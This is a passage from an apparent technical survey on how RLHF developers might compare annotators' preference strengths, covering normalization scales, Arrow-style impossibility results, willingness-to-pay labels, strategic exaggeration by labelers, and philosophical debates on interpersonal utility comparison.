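Even with unlimited choices from every annotator, a developer cannot tell how large one person's unit of utility is compared with another's. The developer can get around this by giving each person a scale computed from that person's own preferences. For example, the developer can divide all of K's Bradley-Terry strengths by the gap in strength between K's best and worst responses. Doubling K's β doubles both the strengths and the gap, so the result stays the same. This procedure, called normalization, uses only information that can be estimated from choices, given enough labels from each person. However, the ranking of two responses then depends on which other responses are in the set and which of several plausible scales the developer uses.

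### Three scales

Let *L*, *H* and *m* be the lowest, highest and mean utility that a person gives to a set of *n* responses.

| Scale | Scaled utility of response *x* | What becomes equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (*u*(*x*) − *L*) / (*H* − *L*) | The gap between best and worst |
| Sum | (*u*(*x*) − *L*) / Σ(*u*(*y*) − *L*) | The total utility above the worst response |
| Variance | (*u*(*x*) − *m*) / √(Σ(*u*(*y*) − *m*)² / *n*) | The standard deviation |

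The sums run over all *n* responses. If an annotator is indifferent among all of them, the gap is zero and we can't divide by it, but that annotator cannot affect the ranking anyway.

Relative utilitarianism, the rule that Dhillon and Mertens derived from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, adds up utilities on the range scale. Defenders of this scale considered it fair because it treats everyone's best and worst options alike. Sen objected in 1970 that the sum scale, which makes everyone's utilities add up to 1, is just as symmetrical. Intuitively, the sum scale gives each person one vote to divide among the options. Gölz and colleagues describe a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person votes for a single option with a probability equal to its utility on this scale, so the vote counts estimate the total utilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical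 normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject both scales in favor of scaling by variance.

The choice can change the winner. Suppose annotators P and Q judge four responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's utility | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Q's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, range scale | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, sum scale | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |
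| Total, variance scale | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0 |

The variance totals include a constant that sets response 4 to 0. On the range scale, P and Q have equal influence, and response 2 wins because P gets a little utility from it. P is nearly indifferent among three of the four responses, so P's standard deviation is only 0.43, compared with 0.5 for Q. Dividing each annotator's utilities by their standard deviation puts P's favorite 2.35 above P's worst response and Q's favorites only 2 above Q's worst, so response 1 wins. Before choosing a scale, the developer has to decide whether someone who cares about a single response should have more influence over it than someone who divides the responses into good and bad.

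### Why independence fails

On all three scales, a person's scaled utility has the form (*u* − *c*)/*k*, where *c* and *k* come from that person's own utilities. If we replace *u* with *au* + *b*, then *c* becomes *ac* + *b* and *k* becomes *ak*, so

(*au* + *b* − *ac* − *b*) / (*ak*) = (*u* − *c*) / *k*.

The totals therefore stay the same when we rescale and shift each person's utilities separately. This is the invariance condition for cardinal information without comparison, so by Sen's theorem the rule cannot satisfy unrestricted domain, Pareto, IIA and no dictator together. It satisfies unrestricted domain because the totals give a ranking for every combination of preferences, Pareto because *k* is positive, and no dictator because the formula is the same for everyone. It therefore violates IIA, as do the totals on any other scale of this form.

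The next example uses range scaling. P and Q first judge responses *a*, *b* and *c*, and then a fourth response, *d*, is added.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's utility | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total without *d* | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | |
| Q's scaled utility with *d* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total with *d* | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

*b* wins without *d*. Adding *d* extends Q's scale to include a response that Q strongly dislikes, so Q's preference for *b* over *a* shrinks from Q's full range to half of it, and *a* wins. P's scale does not change, because *d* falls between P's best and worst responses.

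With the same numbers, rescaling violates IIA even if the set of responses never changes. Suppose *d* is in the set from the start and Q initially gives it a utility of 0. Then *b* wins with 1.2. If Q later lowers *d*'s utility to −1, *a* wins, although nobody has changed their mind about *a* or *b*. Variance scaling produces the same reversal.

Q now has a reason to lie, because reporting 0 for *d* would bring *b* back. The forum post *comparing utilities* notes this weakness of range scaling and suggests that the best strategy, in the extreme, is to pick a threshold and report 1 for everything above it and 0 for everything below. If everyone did this, the reports would contain almost no information about intensity.

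Supporters of relative utilitarianism accept the violation of IIA as necessary. Dhillon and Mertens open their article by quoting the argument that IIA has to fail if comparisons between people must rest on which options each person is indifferent between. The only evidence that someone strongly prefers *a* to *b* would then be how that person compares *a* and *b* with other options, which makes those options relevant. This defense is good when the other options are sensible benchmarks, but weaker when *d* is in the set only because a language model wrote it.

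### Range scaling as equal capacity

The most direct argument for the range scale starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which does not fix each person's weight. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a premise that makes the weights equal. They measure a person's strength of preference with gambles between that person's best and worst options. In the last example, before *d* is added, P considers *b* as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of *a* and an 80% chance of *c*. Moving from *b* to *a* is therefore worth as much to P as an increase of 80 percentage points in the chance of getting *a* instead of *c*.

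Their impartiality axiom says that if two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of the range-scaled utilities. If one person gains some amount δ and the other loses δ, social utility changes by *w*₁δ − *w*₂δ, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. Society is indifferent, so this change must be zero and the weights must be equal. The argument requires such a conflict for every two people, and one always exists if, for each person, some pair of lotteries matters to that person and nobody else. Mongin had claimed that equal weights require a condition linking different lists of preferences, but Karni and Weymark derive them from a single list.

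The axiom compares people by treating 10 percentage points for one person as equal to 10 for another. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgment and acknowledge that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. If well-being had an objective measure, range-scaled utilities would be unlikely to match it. But Karni and Weymark doubt that adding up objective well-being would be more appealing, because it would favor people with a greater capacity for it. If a connoisseur and a layperson have two bottles of wine to share, for example, range scaling gives the connoisseur no advantage, because the gap between the bottles is 1 for each of them.

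The assumption of equal capacity is most plausible when the options include things that are very good and very bad for everyone. Four competent answers to a question about spreadsheets probably don't include such extremes. One user may barely notice the difference between the best and worst answers, while another could lose a day's work, but range scaling sets the difference to 1 for both users.

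### Variance scaling as equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right and want to give each theory its due influence. The same mathematics applies when people disagree with each other, and they claim in their abstract that variance scaling is the most plausible way to give individuals, as well as theories, "equal say".

They object that range scaling ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value is limited, from ten billion lives of agony at the bottom to ten billion happy lives at the top. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family with a lie. Range scaling makes one lie as wrong under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism,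 so she must tell the truth. The same problem can arise between two annotators. If one sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and the other reserves the extremes for rare disasters, the first will win most ordinary disagreements in which they find one response acceptable and the other unacceptable.

They also offer two positive arguments, each of which defines "equal say" mathematically. The first measures how far a person is from having no influence at all. We can treat a person's utilities for *n* responses as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Someone who is completely indifferent lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no say. The closest point on that line has every coordinate equal to the person's mean utility, *m*, so the distance to it is

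√(Σ(*u*(*y*) − *m*)²),

which is the standard deviation times √*n*. Putting everyone at the same distance from indifference therefore gives everyone the same standard deviation.

However, this argument uses straight-line distance. If we define distance as the largest difference on any single response, the distance to the line is half the range, and the same argument supports range scaling. If we instead add up the absolute differences, it supports scaling by the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the geometry does not settle which scale to use, although they see some mathematical appeal in straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike.

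The other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about the other annotators, so *x*'s lead over *y* among them is about equally likely to be any number near zero. A new annotator who prefers *y* by a small scaled amount *g* changes the result only if that lead is between 0 and *g*, and the chance of that is proportional to *g*. The annotator gains *g* when the result changes, so the expected benefit is proportional to *g*². The average of *g*² over random pairs of responses is twice the variance of the annotator's scaled utilities, so giving everyone the same expected benefit equalizes the variances. Giving everyone the same average chance of changing a result would instead equalize the average gap between two randomly chosen responses.

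The voting argument is the stronger of the two, since influence matters more when more is at stake. But it does not show that people's gains are really equal, because it measures *g* on the scale it is meant to justify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether such a scale describes how utilities truly compare, is a fair procedure that prevents people with enormously strong preferences from dominating, or is a way to reach a decision when there is no true comparison. They also consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Annotators can be treated unfairly, so the fairness argument suits them better than the theories Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly discuss.

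### Whose influence grows and whose shrinks

All three scales amplify mild preferences. An annotator whose utilities run from 0.50 to 0.51 gets as much influence as one with the same pattern of preferences running from 0 to 1. The scales also reduce the influence that an annotator with one extreme concern has over everything else.

Suppose an annotator's utilities for ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but she assigns −9 to responses that reveal a user's private information. The table shows how much of her influence over ordinary responses remains when the pool includes such responses, compared with a pool that has none.

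| Share of privacy violations in the pool | Range scale | Sum scale | Variance scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

On the range scale, a single violation in a pool of any size cuts her influence over ordinary responses by 90%. On the variance scale, the loss depends on how often violations appear. If every annotator felt the same way about privacy, all their scales would shrink together and the ranking of ordinary responses would not change. The loss therefore falls on people whose strong concerns others do not share. This counts against calling it fair on the grounds that she has used most of her influence on privacy.

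The sum scale also gives strong likes more weight than strong dislikes. Suppose one annotator loves one of ten responses and finds the other nine equally useless. The scaled gap between the loved response and the rest is 1. If another annotator finds one response insulting and the other nine equally good, the gap is 1/9. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the sum scale because these two patterns are mirror images and ought to have equal influence.

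Variance scaling has no such bias, but it is sensitive to duplicates. In the first example with P and Q, response 1 won on the variance scale. If the language model also produces a paraphrase of response 1 that both annotators value exactly as much, P's standard deviation rises to 0.48 and Q's falls to 0.49. The total for response 1 is then 2.07, and response 2 wins with 2.14. The sum scale also switches to response 2, while exact copies have no effect on range scaling. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes indifference to such cloning among the properties it uses to compare normalizations. Without this property, the winner can depend on how many paraphrases the language model produces, as it can with Borda scores. Switching from variance to range scaling avoids this problem but makes the result more sensitive to rare, extreme responses.

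### Fixing the set of responses in advance

A developer could prevent some of these reversals by setting everyone's scale once, on a fixed list of responses. Each response on the list would then have a fixed total, so making some unavailable could not change the order of the rest. Arrow's IIA would still fail, however, because Q's opinion of *d* would still affect how *a* ranks against *b*.

The alternative is to compute new scales for each decision, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the narrow approach. They prove that it can produce cycles whichever statistic the scale uses. When only two options are available, everyone who has a preference gets the same gap between them, so all information about intensity is lost and adding up the scaled utilities amounts to a majority vote. In the business-plan example, annotator 1 preferred A to B by 1 and annotator 2 preferred B to A by 10. If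 we rescale their utilities separately for each compared pair, the gaps become equal and the majority cycle returns.

The same choice arises between prompts. Suppose one annotator cares nine times as much about the answer to a medical question as about the wording of a poem, a second annotator has the opposite priorities, and they disagree about both. If we scale each prompt separately, they tie on both. If we scale across the two prompts together, the first annotator has 0.9 of a point at stake on the medical question and the second has 0.1, so the first gets the preferred medical answer and the second gets the preferred poem. Both are better off than if a coin flip settled each tie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor the broad approach for the similar reason that a decision can matter much more to one party than to another.

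For open-ended text, however, nobody can list every possible response. The worst ones would be responses that no annotator has seen, yet they would determine everyone's unit on the range scale. Variance scaling also requires knowing how common each response is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior, meaning the probabilities that person would assign before seeing any evidence. They admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls in such a distribution, but say they are describing which decision is correct, not how to find it. That defense doesn't help a developer, who has to compute a score. The language model's own sampling probabilities are an obvious substitute for the prior, but using them brings back the dependence on paraphrases.

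A more practical option is to use fixed reference points. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes relative utilitarianism as giving a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" one a utility of 0, and notes that these are generally the best and worst options. A developer could instead ask every annotator about the same two reference answers for each prompt, one clear and correct and the other useless, and measure all other preferences against the gap between them. Adding new responses would then not change anyone's scale. But the method only works if everyone prefers the good reference answer, and it gives the most weight to annotators who see little difference between the two, because dividing by a small gap inflates all their other preferences.

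### Normalization in research on AI feedback

Gölz and colleagues assume in their analysis of distortion that every utility lies between 0 and 1, which is a weaker condition than range scaling. They note that earlier research on distortion made one of three stronger assumptions: that each person's utilities add up to 1, that they span the full range from 0 to 1, or that each is either 0 or 1. Under their own assumption, one person's utilities can run from 0 to 0.01, so some people can have much less at stake than others. The analysis therefore assumes that everyone's utilities are already in a common unit, instead of constructing one by normalization.

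In their worst-case example with β = 5, no method could identify response A, which had the highest average utility because 2.5% of people valued it at 1. Whether missing A is a serious failure or the right result depends on the scale. The range scale raises the utilities that the other 97.5% assign to the remaining responses from 0.01 to 1, so A has the lowest average, 0.025, while each alternative averages 0.975. The variance scale also puts A last. The sum scale puts A first if there are more than 40 responses, because the large group then has to divide its support among so many alternatives.

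Whitfill and Slocum rescale actual feedback in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They ask how much each labeler would pay to improve a response, then divide that labeler's values by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change which language model is best. But the theorem concerns a single preference, which they interpret as the developer's, and a single constant, so it does not cover dividing different people's values by different numbers before pooling them. Suppose one labeler would pay $3 to have response A instead of B, and another would pay $1 to have B instead of A. In dollars, A is ahead. If their standard deviations are $6 and $1, the scaled values are 0.5 and 1, and B is ahead.

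Whitfill and Slocum recognize that pooling could involve improper normalization. They report that the pooled values have a single peak and tails that fall off quickly, and conclude that the problem does not appear in aggregate. But dividing by the standard deviation gives every labeler's values the same spread, so the pooled values could have this shape no matter how the labelers' units are truly related. The standard deviation also depends on which pairs each labeler saw. A labeler whose pairs differed mostly in minor points of style would have a small standard deviation and so gain influence.

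Developers who train a separate reward model for each group face the same decision when they combine the scores. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the models, which leaves each group's scores in units of its choice noise. Rescaling each model's scores to the same standard deviation would remove the effect of noise, but the result would depend on the responses used for the rescaling. In their example, a response offended 10% of people and mildly pleased the rest. Rescaling on only that response and its alternative makes the gap between their scores the same size for both groups, so the offensive response wins. If the developer instead uses a wider set of responses, on which the two groups' scores vary by similar amounts, the minority's objection stays about 21 times as strong as the majority's preference, and the offensive response loses.

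## Asking annotators how strongly they prefer

A developer could ask annotators how much better one response is than another, instead of rescaling existing feedback. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum ask people what they would pay for an improvement, and their results show that the answers contain useful information. However, the amounts are not comparable between people, and anyone who cares about the result has a reason to exaggerate.

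### What labels on single prompts leave out

Suppose a developer can release one of two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a tax question, and model 2 writes the better birthday toast. A developer who cares more about taxes wants model 1, and one who cares more about toasts wants model 2. Both developers would label the responses the same way, so an algorithm would receive identical data from either, however many labels it had. It would therefore pick the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. This is Whitfill and Slocum's proof that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can always select the most preferred model.

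The proof assumes that labels follow preferences without error. If labels are noisy, how often annotators choose one response over another might show which improvement matters more. But people can be as consistent about trivial improvements as about vital ones, as with the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice.

Information about preference strength is missing because each label concerns a single prompt. A developer who compared the two whole models would need only one ordinal judgment to choose between them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if preferences between whole models satisfy the expected-utility axioms, they determine the reward of every response, apart from one overall scale and a separate constant for each prompt. But a labeler might need weeks to decide between two real models, and it is quicker to ask how much better one response is than another. If stated payments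 match reward differences and the data cover every pair of responses, the model with the highest average reward is the one the developer prefers.

### The willingness-to-pay experiments

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The labelers saw pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one, and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it over the other. For some of the data, they compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset contains over 25,000 of these judgments, and the labelers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one case, a labeler valued a proper explanation of data structures at 6.34 when the alternative read only "#NAME?". In another, a labeler valued a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" at only 0.13 when the alternative was also accurate.

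The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly, but labelers can name a large sum if they never have to pay it.

In the first experiment, two models gave different responses to three prompts. For each prompt, labelers chose a response and stated their willingness to pay. They then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used the answers on single prompts to decide how to mix the two models, and compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices without fitting a separate reward model, and the cardinal version also uses the stated amounts. Because only the mixture can be adjusted, DPO in effect favors the model that wins on more prompts, while the cardinal version favors the model with the larger total willingness to pay.

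The cardinal version favored the model the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the cardinal version was right 44 times and DPO 16 times, counting both as right in the 12 cases where the labeler was indifferent. This is good evidence that payments reveal trade-offs that choices do not, because the same person supplied the payments and judged the whole models.

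The results were weaker when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot, using the small language model Mistral-7B, with both DPO and the cardinal version. With exact reward differences from a reward model, the cardinal version reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but people cannot give numbers with that precision. With the human data, the cardinal version agreed with labelers on 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO on 51.1%. The cardinal version did better than DPO when pairs were weighted by the stated payments (56.7% against 52.8%) but worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). These percentages depend heavily on the training settings. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, both methods agreed with labelers on only 34% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

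On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, the cardinal version won 5.9% of the time and DPO won 3.8%. The relative gain is 55%, but both win rates are low.

The cardinal version had 56% lower error in predicting held-out payments. A difference in units probably doesn't explain all of this, because Whitfill and Slocum gave the payments the same spread as Bradley-Terry scores for training. But the cardinal version has an advantage on this test because it was trained to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also criticize the Bradley-Terry model because the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would predict. This is weak evidence, because the model's logistic curve describes errors in judging a single pair, whereas the payments come from many pairs that differ by different amounts.

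### Why payments do not compare people

Whitfill and Slocum say they do not face a social choice problem because they are optimizing only the developer's preference. Their theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts, not people. They pool the five labelers' rescaled payments and treat them all as estimates of the developer's preference, but the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared test set.

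The proof also works with people in place of prompts, but payments no longer solve the problem. We can compare one developer's payments for a better tax answer and a better toast because they come from the same budget, but annotators K and M have separate budgets.

Let λᵢ be the value of a dollar to person *i*. The most that person *i* will pay for *x* instead of *y* is then

[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)] / λᵢ.

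This formula assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that each dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how many they have already spent. Suppose K has a low income and would pay $2 for *x*, while M has a high income and would pay $10 for *y*. In dollars, *y* wins. But if a dollar is worth ten times as much to K as to M, K gains 20 units of utility from *x* and M gains 10 from *y*. We can't tell from the payments whether this is so, because doubling both K's utilities and the value of a dollar to K would leave K's payments unchanged. The noise scale β caused the same problem for choices.

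Quasi-linearity can also fail for a single person. It is a reasonable approximation when only a few dollars are involved, but nobody can pay more than they have, so payments understate how much people care about the largest stakes, such as avoiding a lethal dose.

### Ratings, grades, lotteries and response times

Other methods also measure strength of preference within one person, and each has its own obstacle to comparing people.

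| What the annotator does | What it measures for one person | What can differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| States a payment | The gain relative to the value of a dollar | The value of a dollar |
| Rates each response | The response's position on a personal scale | The zero, the spacing, and the meaning of the criterion |
| Grades a preference as slight or strong | The range in which the gap falls | Where each grade begins |
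| Chooses between lotteries | The gap relative to that between two reference outcomes | The size of the reference gap |
| Takes some time to choose | How quickly one response comes to seem better | Speed, caution, and how readily a benefit registers |

Ratings are easy to collect, but a person may not use the scale consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or similar content more than once. One annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another saw two differently worded versions of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and rated the harmfulness of one at 100 and the other at 0.

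These are extreme cases. For three pairs of equivalent requests, 71% of annotators' ratings differed by 15 points or less within a pair, and 17% differed by more than 30. Ratings therefore contain information, but a 30-point gap sometimes reflects only the wording. The errors also do not cancel out, because the less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

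Repeating questions cannot detect every difference in how people use a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both could answer consistently while their ratings measure different things.

In many datasets, annotators mark whether a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. The developer then has to decide how large a score gap each grade represents. For Llama 2, Meta used four grades and tried adding margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the required score gap, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta dropped these margins for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished after scaling.

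Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the boundaries between grades along with the responses' scores, instead of setting the boundaries by hand. Their model adds noise to the difference between two responses' scores and predicts the grade from the interval in which the result falls. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the true one about 85% of the time. But the model uses the same boundaries for every annotator, so if K says "significantly better" about gaps that M calls slight, it will treat K's preferences as stronger.

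Equal spacing can still work well. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) treats the grades as equally spaced and estimates a noise scale for each prompt. The paper's best version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts. However, a reward model judged the comparisons, and the method also corrected for response length, so the result does not show how much the grades contributed.

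**Choices between lotteries.** An annotator could choose between response B for certain and a lottery between A and C. Such choices measure the gaps between responses in Harsanyi's sense, but people make mistakes here too. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, show how to estimate one person's utility function from these error-prone choices. They prove that, under certain conditions on the lotteries, the estimate converges to the true function as the data grow. Their method can use prior knowledge about the function, for example that it always rises or that it flattens out. Such constraints suit amounts of money better than chatbot responses, which have no natural order. Even a perfect estimate would leave each person's unit of utility arbitrary, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

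**Response times.** People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, an observation that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) traces to cognitive experiments. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the evidence starts at 0, drifts at a rate equal to the reward difference *d*, and triggers a choice on reaching ½ or −½. The choice probabilities then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average time is

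tanh(*d*/2) / (2*d*),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If we score the two possible choices as 1 and −1, the average choice is tanh(*d*/2). Dividing the average choice by the average time therefore gives 2*d*, which is proportional to the reward difference.

Response times could therefore help with annotators who almost never change their minds. When *d* increases from 4 to 8, the choice rate rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which is hard to detect, but the average response time falls by almost half.

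The formula assumes everyone has the same boundaries, although cautious people may wait for more evidence before choosing. With enough repeated judgments, we could estimate each person's boundaries from their choices and response times together. But we still couldn't tell how much drift a given benefit produces in different people. If K's utilities doubled and each unit of utility produced half as much drift, K's choices and response times would stay the same.

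Real response times are also noisy. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of choices by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations for each comparison. They ranked response times only within each worker, to avoid comparing fast workers with slow ones. The times gave no useful signal, possibly because workers also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using workers' own statements of whether a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

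Agreement among the four annotators worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points, but it measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it.

### Why people would exaggerate

Suppose the developer adds up stated payments, and K and M know this. If both are honest, *y* wins by $10 to $2. If nobody has to pay, K can reverse the result by claiming that *x* is worth $20, and M can reverse it again by claiming $50 for *y*, so whoever names the largest number wins.

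Comparisons do not prevent this, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently annotators pick one option. An annotator who would honestly pick *x* 70% of the time can exaggerate by picking it every time. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to influence the final policy. It shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse labelers are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

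Their example involves a feature that nobody cares about. If the response one labeler wants is the only one with footnotes, for instance, that labeler can pretend to care enormously about footnotes and raise the response's average score without contradicting the other labelers on anything they value.

Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to any procedure in which each person takes an action, such as submitting a ranking, giving scores or naming a sum of money, and the actions together determine one outcome. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible, people may have any preferences among them, and everyone always has an action that is best for them whatever the others do, then one person must be a dictator. Cardinal reports can avoid Arrow's theorem but not Gibbard's, because Gibbard's already covers reports of any kind.

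With only two outcomes, majority voting gives you no reason to vote against your favorite, since doing so can never help it win. With three, you may do better by supporting your second choice if your favorite has no chance.

Language models choose responses partly at random, so a developer could pick an annotator at random and follow that person's preferences. This procedure, called random dictatorship, gives nobody a reason to lie, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favorite. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favorite response, worth 1 to that annotator and 0 to the others, and an eleventh response is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship yields an average utility of 0.1, while the compromise yields 0.9.

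Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version of Gibbard's theorem to prove that, with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average reward. This is a worst-case limit, and a strategyproof method may do much better when labelers mostly agree.

### Medians, budgets and payments

Restricting the possible preferences or policies makes better methods available. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of a response, then use a cautious version of the median weight. Suppose five labelers' weights for warmth are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the last labeler claims a weight of 300, the mean rises from 1 to 60.4, but the median stays at 1. The method is approximately strategyproof if the policy can adjust each feature independently.

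But the median also ignores honest differences in intensity. If two labelers have a weight of −10 and three have a weight of 1, the median is 1, which favors warmth, although the mean is −3.4, which counts against it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the method approaches the best policy as labelers and data increase, but no median can do so for every population.

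Wojtowicz and colleagues also discard intensity to stop exaggeration. They reduce each person's report to a vote on each pair of responses the model will have to choose between. Each vote has only two outcomes, and a person's utilities from separate choices add up, so each person always does best by voting honestly. But the votes omit the trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum wanted to recover, so people can no longer give way on a choice that matters little to them in return for one that matters a lot.

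A budget keeps some of this information. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work study payments from a fixed budget. If each annotator had 100 points to divide among prompts, nobody could exaggerate every preference at once. But an annotator who expects to win easily on one prompt would still gain by moving points to a closer contest. Like the normalizations, a budget also equalizes people by rule, because it gives someone with little at stake as much total influence as someone with a lot.

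Real payments can remove the incentive to misreport. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, anyone whose report changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others. If K and M are honest, *y* wins and M pays $2, which is what K loses. If K claims that *x* is worth $20, *x* wins, but K pays $10 for something worth only $2 to K. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that people could rank the outcomes in any order. Here the outcomes include payments, and everyone would rather pay less.

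However, the mechanism picks *y* even if a dollar is worth ten times as much to K and K therefore has more at stake. It makes people report their dollar values honestly, but a dollar still doesn't represent the same amount of welfare for everyone. A developer would also have to charge annotators for influencing the model, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical.

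### Annotators with nothing at stake

A developer can reply that paid annotators seldom have a reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers earned about $15 an hour and probably had little to gain from how the finished model would answer other people's questions. This reply works when annotators are applying a standard the developer has set. But annotators who are unaffected by the model's answers have no gains or losses of their own to report. Their stated payments are estimates of how much an improvement matters to someone else, so adding them up does not give the total benefit to users.

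Bonuses can also distort annotators' answers. Whitfill and Slocum paid them for agreement between labelers, which can reward someone for naming a typical amount even if they think the improvement matters far more. The developer could ask users instead, but their stake in the answers would give them a reason to exaggerate.

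## What could justify a comparison between two people

Even if users honestly report what an answer is worth to them, the developer doesn't know whose gain is larger. Yet people easily compare gains in everyday life. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children, Adam and Eve, have to agree on a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. Both accept that Adam's preference is stronger, so they open the chowder. Rossi points out that this shows only that the children believe their preferences are comparable, and there may be no fact that makes the belief true.

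### Robbins and the missing test

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with B's". Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that one of his targets was the argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility because extra money matters less to the rich. Robbins replied that a rich person might in principle get more satisfaction from extra money than a poor person, and that no observation could show otherwise. He knew that people make such comparisons every day, but he thought they were conventions because they have varied across times and places. He called them "essentially normative", though he listed them separately from judgments about which goals are worth pursuing.

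Stanley Jevons had already explained why a test is hard to find. One mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, he wrote, but we could never discover the difference if the ratio were the same in every respect. For the same reason, we can't tell from the choices of annotators K and M how their units compare.

Robbins's point about conventions is weak, since people at different times and places have also disagreed about what causes disease. The missing test is a more serious problem, but Robbins excluded comparisons only from economic science, and he wanted economists to think about ethics as well. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) even describes the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". A developer who accepts Robbins's view can still add up annotators' utilities, but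 has to present the exchange rate between them as a policy rather than a finding.

### Inferring intensity from behavior and physiology

Perhaps we could find a test by observing more than choices. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, considers how much we could learn from signals such as facial expressions, heartbeat and brain activity. Suppose a sensor measures how pleased annotators are to get their preferred response, and it reads 10 for both K and M. As with response times, equal readings wouldn't establish equal gains, because K might gain more than M while each unit of K's utility moved the sensor less.

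List shows that such signals settle the comparison only if we also assume that everyone converts utility into the signal in the same way. With that assumption, a signal that tracks people's gains gives unit comparability, and a signal that tracks how well off they are gives level comparability. Without it, each person still has a separate scale. More accurate sensors wouldn't remove the need for the assumption, because it concerns how the readings relate to utility.

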